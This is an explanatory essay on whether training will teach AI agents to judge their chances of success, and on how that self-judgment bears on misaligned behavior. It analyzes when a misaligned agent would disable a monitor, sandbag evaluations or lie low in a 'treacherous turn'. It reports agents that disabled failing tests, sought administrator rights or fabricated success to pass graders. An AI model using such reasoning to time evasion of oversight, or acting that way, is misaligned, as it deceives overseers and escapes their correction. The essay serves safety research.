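# Whether capability training will teach AI agents to judge their own chances of success

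## What it means for an agent to know its own chances, and why it matters for misbehavior

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It makes a plan, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results and chooses its next step. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the older use of language models, in which the model took a question and returned an answer. Each step an agent takes builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect everything after it, and the finished output gives little indication of where the mistake occurred.

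Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader checks the outcome (by running a program's tests, for instance), and the result becomes a reward, a number the training procedure uses to make the actions that led to good results more likely. Over many attempts, the agent gets better at whatever is rewarded. In the simplest setup, task-only reward, the reward depends only on whether the agent succeeds, regardless of what it said about its chances. An agent that fails therefore gets the same reward whether it promised success or warned of failure. Developers can also add a calibration reward, which scores the agent's stated chances of success against what happened.

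### Estimates before, during and after a task

A success estimate is the probability an agent gives that it will succeed at a task, or that it has succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) write it as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", given the information available at that moment. They adapted it from earlier work on P(IK), the "probability that I know", which concerned single questions. A model can name the capital of France if it has stored the answer, but whether it can fix a bug depends on a chain of edits, commands and test runs that has yet to happen.

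The information behind the estimate changes as the work goes on. Kaddour and colleagues had a model attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding repairs to real software, and had a separate run of the same model estimate each attempt's chance of success. Before the work started, the estimating run could read the code but not change or execute it. It then looked at the attempt a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and finally at the finished patch. For an error in a login service, the estimates rose from 72% to 78% to 92%. When the researchers told the model to look for bugs before answering, it still gave 85%, but the patch failed. Such overconfidence was typical in the study, where one model estimated its chances at 77% on average and succeeded 22% of the time.

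A good early estimate would help a user decide whether to give the agent the task. Later estimates can help the user decide whether to stop the agent midway and whether a person should check the result before anyone relies on it.

### Calibration and discrimination

"Knowing one's chances" covers two abilities, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. It discriminates if it gives higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail.

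Two agents could each attempt ten tasks and solve five, yet differ in how they judge their chances. The first estimates a 50% chance of success on every task. Its estimates match its overall success rate but don't show which tasks it will solve. Lin and colleagues note that a forecaster who always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The second agent estimates 90% on each task it goes on to solve and 80% on each task it goes on to fail. Its estimates separate the two groups perfectly, but they average 85% when its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

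Researchers use three measures to keep these abilities apart:

- AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.
- Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bins, takes the gap between average estimate and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks.
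- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies all three measures to agents' stated probabilities that a task is feasible. It uses AUROC to test the ranking of those probabilities and the other two to test their values. The two agents above score as follows.

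| Measure | Constant agent | Ranking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success estimate | 50% | 85% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 35 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error (ten bins) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The ranking agent has the worse Brier score even though its estimates carry far more information. In a standard decomposition that Lin and colleagues describe, the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating the cases, plus a term fixed by the overall success rate. The constant agent gets 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The ranking agent gets 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.325, because its miscalibration penalty exceeds its credit. Expected calibration error also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Putting the 80% and 90% estimates in one bin would lower the ranking agent's error from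 0.45 to 0.35.

Anyone with access to an agent's track record can correct its calibration. An observer who knows the ranking agent's record can read its 90% as "will succeed" and its 80% as "will fail", and be right every time. No such translation helps with the constant agent. Kaddour and colleagues found a milder version of the constant agent's problem in OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Rescaling its after-the-fact estimates to fit its record cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the rescaling kept the estimates in the same order, and that order was poor, with an AUROC of 0.58. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent can tell its likely successes from its likely failures.

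On a long task, unlike a single question, an agent could judge the chances of each step very well and still have little idea whether its whole plan will work. Multiplying the chances of the steps can give the wrong answer when the steps depend on one another. Lin and colleagues give a small example in which a task has two steps, both must work, and each works half the time. The product is one quarter. But if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is one half. If one needs heads and the other tails, the true chance is zero. The step estimates are perfectly calibrated in both cases. The calculation assumes that a failed step cannot be repaired, which is often untrue of agents that can retry.

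### Why a misaligned agent needs to know its chances

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which models earn less if they misjudge their own chances. Each model could accept or decline a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The contracts were chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which contracts it could fulfil would average fifty cents per offer.

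With those stakes, the sensible action threshold, the success estimate above which an agent should go ahead, is 50%. More generally, if success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, going ahead is worthwhile when the probability of success exceeds L / (G + L). The constant agent's estimate is exactly 50% for every contract, so it has no basis for choosing among them. The ranking agent accepts all ten because even its estimates for doomed tasks exceed 50%, and it breaks even too. Somebody would have to correct the scale of its estimates before it could profit from its excellent discrimination.

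The same arithmetic applies to a misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals its developers did not intend and would not want. Suppose such an agent could advance its goals by switching off a monitor or copying credentials it has no right to. If the attempt fails, people will notice and may retrain the agent or shut it down. If the agent stands to lose nine times what it would gain, its threshold is 90%. An agent whose 90% estimates come true only half the time will go ahead, and half of its attempts will expose it. Another agent with the same goals and skill, but an accurate view of its chances, will hold back and look well behaved. The two agents' records will look very different only because one judges its own chances better.

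Barkan and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill. To hit a chosen score, the model has to know which questions it can answer. For example, a model might be able to solve 60 questions out of 100 but believe it can solve 90, including those 60. To score 50, it would deliberately fail 40 of the 90 and try its best on the other 50. It would get only about two thirds of those right, for a score of about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their target scores by enough that evaluators would probably notice. How suspicious a score of 33 looks would depend on what the evaluators had reason to expect.

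They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits the risk from several kinds of misalignment, and that calibration could improve quickly. But their measurements come from ordinary coding work. An agent might be good at estimating its chances of fixing a bug and bad at estimating its chances of fooling a monitor, or the reverse. They suggest directly measuring how well models estimate their chances of fooling a monitor, in experiments where the models try to slip harmful code past one.

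### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

The idea that a misaligned AI might wait until it is strong enough to act against people is older than language-model agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once they cannot stop it. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides this process into stages. At low intelligence, the AI can do only simple, useful tasks, so its unwanted values make no practical difference. At an intermediate level, it realizes that its values differ from what people want, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend otherwise. At a high level, it takes control and stops pretending.

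Bostrom needed the idea to answer a natural proposal, which is to keep the AI in a closed environment, test it many times, and release it only if it behaves well throughout. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this the empirical testing objection. Bostrom's reply is that an AI with unfriendly goals would also behave well in the tests, in order to be released. Danaher thinks this reply may prove too much. If good behavior never counts as evidence of good values, it is hard to see what test result could reassure anyone. He compares the reply to some theists' answer to the problem of evil, which holds that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so no amount of apparently pointless suffering counts against God's existence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a related objection in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review that shares its main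 title with Bostrom's book. He argued that writers on AI risk often discuss arguments that disaster is possible as though they had shown it to be likely.

Goertzel's more specific criticism concerns the middle stage. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argued that a learning system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them. Lies quickly become complicated to keep up. Goertzel had in mind a system that people teach consistently as it grows toward human-level intelligence and that has little computing power to spare beyond its assigned work. Baum and colleagues turned the criticism into a prediction, which they named the sordid stumble, that an AI that fails to acquire the right values will reveal its bad ones before it becomes skilled enough to hide them. They also point out that whether an AI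 can hide its values depends on how closely people examine it as well as on its skill.

Both stories depend on the AI's self-judgment, though neither emphasizes it. The AI in Bostrom's middle stage has to estimate that open defiance would fail for now and that pretence would succeed. An AI that deceived well but overrated its strength would strike too soon, and people would see it fail. Good self-judgment also weakens Goertzel's argument somewhat. An agent that knows it is a poor liar can avoid most lies by doing the work people give it, which takes no elaborate story unless somebody asks about its goals. Lying low, which means behaving well for now because misbehavior would fail, may take less skill than the phrase "web of lies" suggests.

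Some misaligned behavior involves no such calculation. In an Alignment Forum post written with a colleague, Armstrong describes a news service that trains a system to pick stories that readers will label "unbiased". Readers have biases, so the system learns from the start to supply whatever looks fair to each of them, and over time it may learn to shift their opinions toward whatever earns the label most often. It never decides to start lying, so there is no clumsy first lie to catch. Improving such a system's estimate of its own chances would change little. Those estimates matter for agents that weigh whether to act, which are the kind Bostrom and Goertzel were describing.

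When an agent is misaligned, poor self-judgment leads to clumsy misaligned behavior, meaning actions against the wishes of developers or users that fail or get noticed because the agent misjudged its chances or its skill. Some of these failures may be warning shots, which are failed or limited harmful acts that alert people to a larger danger. The visible period is the stretch of AI development in which misaligned agents still act and people still notice. Its length depends partly on whether agents learn to judge themselves. Some writers fear that agents will learn this before they can do serious harm, so that the first grave attempt is also likely to succeed. Does the training that makes agents more capable also make them better judges of their own chances, or does it leave them overconfident? If their judgment improves while some of their goals remain bad, how much of the misbehavior that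 people now see would disappear from view?

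## The case that training will make agents accurate about themselves

Some people who write about AI risk expect overconfidence to fade as agents become more useful. An agent that misjudges its chances of success wastes effort on tasks it cannot finish and damages things it could have left alone. Developers and customers dislike this, so on this view commercial pressure will lead to agents that judge their chances accurately. The strength of that pressure depends on how much an agent gains by knowing its chances.

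### What self-knowledge is worth

Suppose an agent can either attempt a task or decline it. Success earns R, failure costs L, and declining, or asking a person for help, is worth h. If the true probability of success is p, an attempt is worth pR − (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should go ahead only if

pR − (1 − p)L > h.

The action threshold is therefore (L + h) / (R + L). When h is zero, this is the same as the earlier rule for the coding contracts.

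Suppose an agent can do half of its tasks, with R = 1 and h = 0. If it has perfect self-knowledge, it attempts only the tasks it can do and earns an average of 0.5 per task, whatever the penalty for failure. A "blind" agent, which cannot tell which tasks it can do, does best by either attempting everything or declining everything.

| Cost of failure (L) | Attempt everything | Decline everything | Perfect self-knowledge | Gain over the better blind policy |
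|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent gains nothing from knowing its chances of success if failure carries no penalty. If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success, that knowledge adds half a unit per task. Larger penalties don't increase the gain, because a sensible agent without that knowledge would decline every task, though an overconfident one would keep attempting tasks and losing.

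A positive h has a similar effect. If a person can get 0.2 out of each task the agent hands over, an agent with perfect self-knowledge earns 0.6 per task even when L is zero, while an agent that attempts everything still earns 0.5. The advantage of self-knowledge depends on how much worse it is to fail than to decline, which is L + h. The optimistic view therefore depends on failure being worse than declining.

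Many tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, then abstaining is never the best response, however confident the model is. The paper proposes telling models to answer only when they are more than t confident, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, which is nine points when t = 0.9.

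*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of this rule for short factual questions, and cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive to estimate its chances accurately but does not ensure that it does so. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty sets a single threshold. An agent that always trains with L equal to R needs to learn only whether its chances are above or below 50%, and gains nothing by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% one. To learn the whole scale, it would have to train with many different ratios of L to R.

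Models have missed much of the available gain. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), a companion post to their paper, Barkan, Black and Sourbut calculated what OpenAI's GPT-4.1, since superseded, would earn on contracts with R = L = 1. Its estimates of success were so high that it would accept every contract and make no profit. With the best possible cut-off, the same estimates would earn it about 0.1 per contract. Earning the remaining 0.4 would require better discrimination.

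### Why long tasks make failure costly

A failed attempt at a long task can waste hours of work and run up a large bill, while a wrong answer to a single question costs little. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as models use when they reason or chat about code. Providers charge for these chunks of text, so customers pay even when the repair fails.

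Failures also tend to cost more than successes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places and found that failed attempts cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones.

Hard tasks take more work, but Bai and colleagues suspect that agents also lack a reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. They compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that none did. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The difference between models suggests that training can affect how long an agent persists. It is weaker evidence that training improves self-judgment, because the GPT-5 models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved.

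*Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards success and penalizes attempts that use many tokens. Under a reward like this, an agent that keeps working on a task it will fail scores worse than one that gives up early. But successful attempts are penalized for their tokens too, so an agent could respond by working less on every task, without learning which ones it will fail.

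Longer tasks also magnify errors of self-judgment. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which every step has the same independent chance p of going right and the agent never repairs a mistake, so its chance of completing t steps is p^t. An agent that believes each of 20 steps is 98% safe expects to succeed 0.98^20 = 67% of the time. If each step is really 95% safe, its actual chance is 0.95^20 = 36%, so overestimating each step by three percentage points makes it overestimate its chance of completing the task by 31 points.

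That is enough to reverse the decision. With R = L = 1 and h = 0, the agent goes ahead expecting to gain 0.34 and instead loses 0.28 on average. It also believes it has better than even odds on tasks of up to 34 steps, when its true limit is 13.

Real agents can do better than the simple model predicts, because they can sometimes repair mistakes. They can also do worse. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many steps, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier errors became more likely to make new ones. Seeing earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science, and found that after a first mistake agents often failed to recover and rarely caught the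 error themselves.

An agent that knew how often it made mistakes would know when its work was worth checking. Suppose the agent whose steps each succeed 95% of the time divides its 20 steps into four blocks of five, checks each block perfectly, and can redo a faulty block once. Its chance of success rises from 36% to 81%. If it believes each step succeeds 98% of the time, it will expect a smaller rise, from 67% to 96%, and will skip some checks that would have been worth making.

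The same reasoning applies to the decision to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats each further step of exploration as using up money, time and the user's patience, so the best moment to stop depends on how uncertain the agent still is. That moment can be hard to recognize. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents in long research tasks often drop one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through is not a reliable sign that the attempt will fail.

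### Choosing between plans

An agent on a long task also has to choose between plans, and to choose well it needs some knowledge of which plan is more likely to work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. The robot should look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, but try the repair if engineers are scarce.

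They prove a general result by working backward from such choices. Consider an agent that can pursue any goal of up to n stages and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By offering it carefully chosen pairs of goals and watching which it pursues, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given result. The estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

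For an even chance (P = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 stages and about 0.05 at 201 stages. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not encode these probabilities. Competence at long tasks therefore requires accurately predicting the results of one's actions, which is perhaps the best theoretical support for the view that training will make agents accurate about themselves.

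The theorem applies to finite environments that the agent observes completely and whose rules stay fixed, so it doesn't cover most offices and codebases. It also concerns information implicit in the agent's choices, and an agent might choose well while stating poor estimates of its success. To pick the better of two plans, an agent only needs to rank them correctly, so a robot that overrates all its plans equally will still pick the best one. But reward should train a robot out of overrating only its own repairs, because that error makes it fail to fetch the engineer.

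### Selection in training and in markets

Even if accurate self-judgment helps agents succeed, something has to select for it. In *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023), McCluskey asked whether an AI might attempt a takeover because it wrongly believed it would win. One respondent doubted that overconfidence would do much to determine which AI tried first. The respondent predicted that training would select against badly calibrated AIs, for instance because they would lose a lot of money on the stock market, and found it hard to imagine an AI smart enough to be dangerous yet so wrong about its chances.

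The stock-market example describes harsh selection against overconfidence, which can ruin an agent even if nobody asks how confident it is. Suppose a trading agent bets at even money, believes it wins 60% of the time, and stakes a fifth of its current capital on each bet. If it actually wins half the time, it will have about 13% of its starting capital left after 50 wins and 50 losses.

Some advocates go further and argue that a capable agent would correct its own overconfidence. If the agent consistently overestimates its chances, any record of its past attempts will show this, and it can lower its estimates. As with the rescaled estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex, this would fix poor calibration but not poor discrimination, meaning the agent would be no better at telling which attempts are more likely to succeed.

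In their companion post, Barkan, Black and Sourbut write that they, too, expected newer models to know their own capabilities better, because training on agentic tasks would improve this trait. In the full paper, Barkan and colleagues also expected training in step-by-step reasoning to encourage calibrated confidence and a readiness to change course. Their measurements mostly went against both expectations, though few of the models they tested had been through the long agentic training runs that optimists have in mind.

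How much selection favors accurate self-judgment depends on how much it also favors skill. Suppose one agent can do 60% of its tasks and attempts them all, while another can do only 40% but knows exactly which and attempts only those. With R = 1 and h = 0, the first earns 0.6 − 0.4L per task and the second earns 0.4. The first agent earns more as long as a failure loses less than half of what a success earns. Above that threshold, the second earns more despite being a third less capable. Selection for profit can therefore preserve overconfidence as long as failures lose little and skill is improving.

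Part of the argument is that customers who pay for failures will switch to agents that avoid them or ask for help in time. Benchmarks such as *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which scores agents on whether they ask for missing information, reflect some interest in such agents. But wasteful products can stay on the market. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without solving significantly more tasks. The developers were improving other things, and customers may have had no easy way to see the extra cost.

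### Outcome labels from training runs

Agents have an advantage over most people learning calibration because they find out how a great many attempts ended. Reinforcement learning already grades every attempt to compute the reward, and the same grade can serve as the correct answer to the question "will this attempt succeed?"

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows that teaching an agent to predict its success takes little beyond what capability training already produces. A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has an agent make several attempts at the same task and reinforces the actions from attempts that did better than the group's average. Hathidara used it to train an agent that acts in a simulated household for 120 rounds, with four tasks per round and six attempts per task. This produced 2,880 graded attempts, and each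 grade labels every step of its attempt without extra labeling work. The group average, which GRPO already computes, is also a rough probability of success, such as 33% when two of the six attempts succeed.

To turn the labels into a calibration reward, a developer can have the agent estimate its chance of success at each step and set the reward to one minus the Brier score of that estimate. If the true chance is 30%, an estimate of 30% receives an average reward of 0.79, and an estimate of 90% receives 0.43. Honest estimates receive the highest average reward, and in Hathidara's experiments rewards of this kind improved the agent's estimates.

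This lets any developer who wants better self-judgment train for it cheaply. But when the reward depends only on the task, training doesn't compare the success labels with what the agent said about its chances. The labels are also only as accurate as the grader. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that in some runs the grader scored as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted systems or fabricated its success. An agent that learned from those grades would become good at predicting whether it would pass the grader rather than whether it would do the job.

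### What the view predicts

The stronger version of this view is that agents rewarded only for task success will learn to judge their own chances, because they need to do so to succeed at long tasks. The weaker version is that developers will add a reward for calibration, because it costs little and customers want accurate estimates. Researchers can tell the two apart by looking at agents whose success estimates have never been scored, since only the stronger version predicts that these agents' estimates will improve too.

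If either version is right, AUROC should rise as overconfidence falls, on tasks hard enough that the agent still fails a good share of them. A fall in overconfidence alone would not be enough evidence, because it can happen without the agent learning anything about itself. An agent that says 80% before every task is overconfident by 40 points when it succeeds 40% of the time, and perfectly calibrated when it succeeds 80% of the time. The wide gap Kaddour and colleagues measured between estimates and success rates should also close partly because the estimates come down.

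If penalties for failure drive the improvement, then agents penalized for failed attempts during training should judge their chances of success more accurately than equally skilled agents that were not penalized. The difference should be largest on long tasks. If both groups improved equally, the cause would more likely be general ability than the penalties.

As their estimates improve, agents should abandon doomed attempts sooner, so that failed runs no longer cost much more than successful ones. They should also check their work more often where they tend to make mistakes. If successive models completed much longer tasks while their AUROC stayed flat and their failed runs still cost as much as before, that would be strong evidence against this view.

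The view extends to misaligned behavior only if an agent's self-judgment carries over to acts that nobody has graded, because training grades repairs and searches but rarely attempts to get past a monitor. Researchers could test this by training an agent to predict its success at ordinary coding, then measuring, without further training, how well it predicts which of its attempts to evade a monitor will work.

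## The case that overconfidence will persist

People who expect overconfidence to persist can accept the formula for the action threshold but doubt that training penalizes failure enough for the formula to favor caution. They also argue that getting better at tasks could raise agents' estimates of their own success, so that agents become more capable and stay overconfident.

### When failure costs nothing

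Under task-only reward, a failed attempt and a refusal both earn zero, so the agent does best by attempting every task it has any chance of completing. If it correctly gives each of 100 tasks a 10% chance of success and declines them all, it forgoes about ten successes and earns nothing for its accuracy. Training will make it decline less often, even though its doubts were justified. In question answering, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that rewarding only correct answers sharply reduced how often models answered "I don't know". Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining create the same incentive.

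With a zero threshold, training neither penalizes nor rewards false confidence. The agent could attempt all 100 tasks while still giving each a 10% chance of success. The lack of a penalty for failure is therefore a better explanation for why existing overconfidence might survive training than for why it would grow.

Optimists can reply that an agent's effort is limited even when failure carries no penalty, so the agent still has to choose where to apply it. As with the maintenance robot, task-only reward will tend to correct errors that lead to the worse choice, but it won't correct an overestimate that is uniform across the options.

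### Training against giving up

On hard tasks, agents often fail because they stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asked agents to scan code repositories for a set number of items. GPT-4.1 agents with added memory succeeded at 44% to 47% of the tasks. With an outside controller that enforced persistence, they succeeded at 72%.

Training can also make agents persistent, even too persistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) trained a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one working at a command line, and varied how much of each work record the student saw. Successful attempts rose from 78 when the student saw about 4,000 tokens of each record to 111 at 12,000, then leveled off at 110 at 16,000. Students trained on the shortest extracts tended to quit early. Those trained on the longest took more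 steps than they needed, and their successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction, compared with 10.8 at 12,000 tokens.

Although persistence is a habit of action and optimism is a belief, reinforcement learning could strengthen both at once, because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including what the agent wrote about its chances. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at one task under GRPO. In three of them it writes that its fix should work and keeps going, and two of these succeed. In the other three it writes that the task looks hopeless and stops. The group's average reward is 1/3, so each success counts as +2/3 and each failure as −1/3. The hopeful remarks receive a total of +1 and the doubtful ones −1, so the agent will sound more confident next time.

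Part of the new confidence would be justified, since attempts the agent continues are more likely to succeed. The push toward hopeful remarks also fades once every attempt includes them, because they then no longer distinguish successes from failures. But by then the agent may have stopped expressing doubt on tasks where it is warranted.

Imitation could have a stronger effect if developers keep only the records that end well. Suppose 100 attempts reach a third failed fix and 20 of them recover. If a student model is trained on only those 20, carrying on after three failures works every time in its training data, although it actually works a fifth of the time. Dang and colleagues restricted their training data to completed records, a common precaution against teaching bad habits. Reinforcement learning has less of this problem because it also uses failed attempts.

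Current experiments mostly record what agents do, so it is hard to tell from them whether any of this happens. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that were solvable until the researchers broke something in the environment. In one case, the source folder was read-only and only an administrator could change that. A Gemini 3.5 Flash agent had enough evidence of this by its fifth step, but it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test and stopped only when it ran out of steps. Across eight models, agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, but in 33.5% of these runs they used up all 80 steps or hit another limit.

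Chen, Zhao and colleagues blame training aimed at completing tasks, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training. They also did not ask the agents to estimate their chances of success, and one of their results suggests that optimism was not the main cause. When they added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. In the formula, such a tool raises h, the value of asking for help, and so raises the action threshold. An agent convinced that its next attempt would work should have had little reason to use the tool. The effect varied a good deal, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly used the tool at all.

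*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) likewise found that agents often continue with tasks they lack the tools to complete, but it too measured only whether they continued. So there is good evidence that training can produce persistence, some evidence that it can produce too much, and no direct evidence here that it raises agents' estimates of their chances of success. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one to persist and one to stop earlier, then show both the same unfinished attempts and ask each to estimate the chance of success.

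### How choosing inflates estimates

Overconfidence can also arise in an agent whose individual estimates are unbiased. An agent that compares several plans and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick a plan it has overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect and analyzed it for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose an agent considers five plans, each with a true success rate of 0.5. Its estimates are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.62, because the highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations. The agent will succeed half the time, so it will be overconfident by about 12 percentage points on average.

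The error grows with the number of plans. The table uses the same plans and errors, and assumes the errors are independent and normally distributed. Its last column shows how often the best-looking plan clears an action threshold of 0.6, even though none of the plans is good enough to attempt. That threshold is right when a failure loses one and a half times what a success earns.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Chance that the agent goes ahead |
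|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.70 | 99% |

More capable agents can usually think of more plans, so the curse may affect them more. But it weakens when some plans are clearly better than others, because the plan that looks best is then more likely to be the best. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original figures, the average disappointment with three options is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper understated the last two, at 0.22 and 0.05.

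AI systems that improve themselves show the same pattern. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions or solving math problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the procedure kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The paper measured test scores rather than models' estimates of their own success, but an agent that judged its ability from the 16-question scores would be badly overconfident.

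The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average for plans of that kind. If the true success rates have mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

In the five-plan example the true rates are all the same, so s is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0.5. If the true rates varied as much as the errors, an estimate of 0.62 would shrink to 0.56.

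Shrinking estimates can change which plan looks best as well as how good it looks. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the problem, gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors put their labels between 36 and 60. Someone who takes the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of the 50 they would get by discounting the unreliable labels.

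The remedy requires values for m, s and e, and other readers of the same explanation doubted that anyone would know which values to assume in an unfamiliar case. Hu and Tang found that shrinking largely removed the average overstatement across 151 runs, but within particular combinations of model and task, the corrected gains ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias without any assumptions about m and s, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

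Feedback can also help an agent learn how far to trust its expectations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, used one AI agent to improve the software around another. Before each edit, the first agent wrote down which tasks it expected the edit to help. Afterward it compared this prediction with the results and revised a running list of beliefs. In one round it predicted that answering from a summary would help on tasks with long histories. The change fixed five tasks but broke four that had been passing, because the summary overwrote correct answers. The agent then used the summary only when there was no usable answer, and five more tasks passed with none lost. On five benchmarks, this method beat an otherwise identical one without the list by 2 to 15 percentage points on held-out tasks. This is good evidence that agents can learn from checking their predictions,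 but the study did not measure whether those predictions became less optimistic.

A calibration reward could remove the winner's curse more simply. If developers score an agent's estimates for the plans it actually chose, the outcomes already include the effect of choosing, so the agent can learn the correction without knowing the formula. It would still have trouble when a search leads to plans unlike those it has tried. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts past outcomes well and is calibrated on them, but has the wrong shape. The option it ranks highest lies at the edge of the range, where the real payoff is zero. Shrinkage assumes that errors are random, but this error is systematic. An agent searching for an unusual plan could make the same kind of mistake and have no record of similar plans to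 check its estimate against.

### Contests that reward overconfidence

Biologists and political scientists have asked why overconfidence is so common in people if it causes costly mistakes. One answer is that in some contests, individuals who overrate themselves do better than accurate ones. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The evolution of overconfidence*, built a model of two individuals who may each claim a resource worth r:

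1. Each individual has a capability, and the stronger would win a fight.
2. Each misjudges its rival's capability by an amount ε, too high or too low with equal chance. It also adds a fixed bias k to its view of its own capability, and k is positive if it is overconfident.
3. It claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger.
4. If only one of them claims, that one gets r without a fight. If both claim, each pays a cost c and the stronger gets r. If neither claims, neither gets anything.
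5. Over time, the values of k that earn more on average spread through the population.

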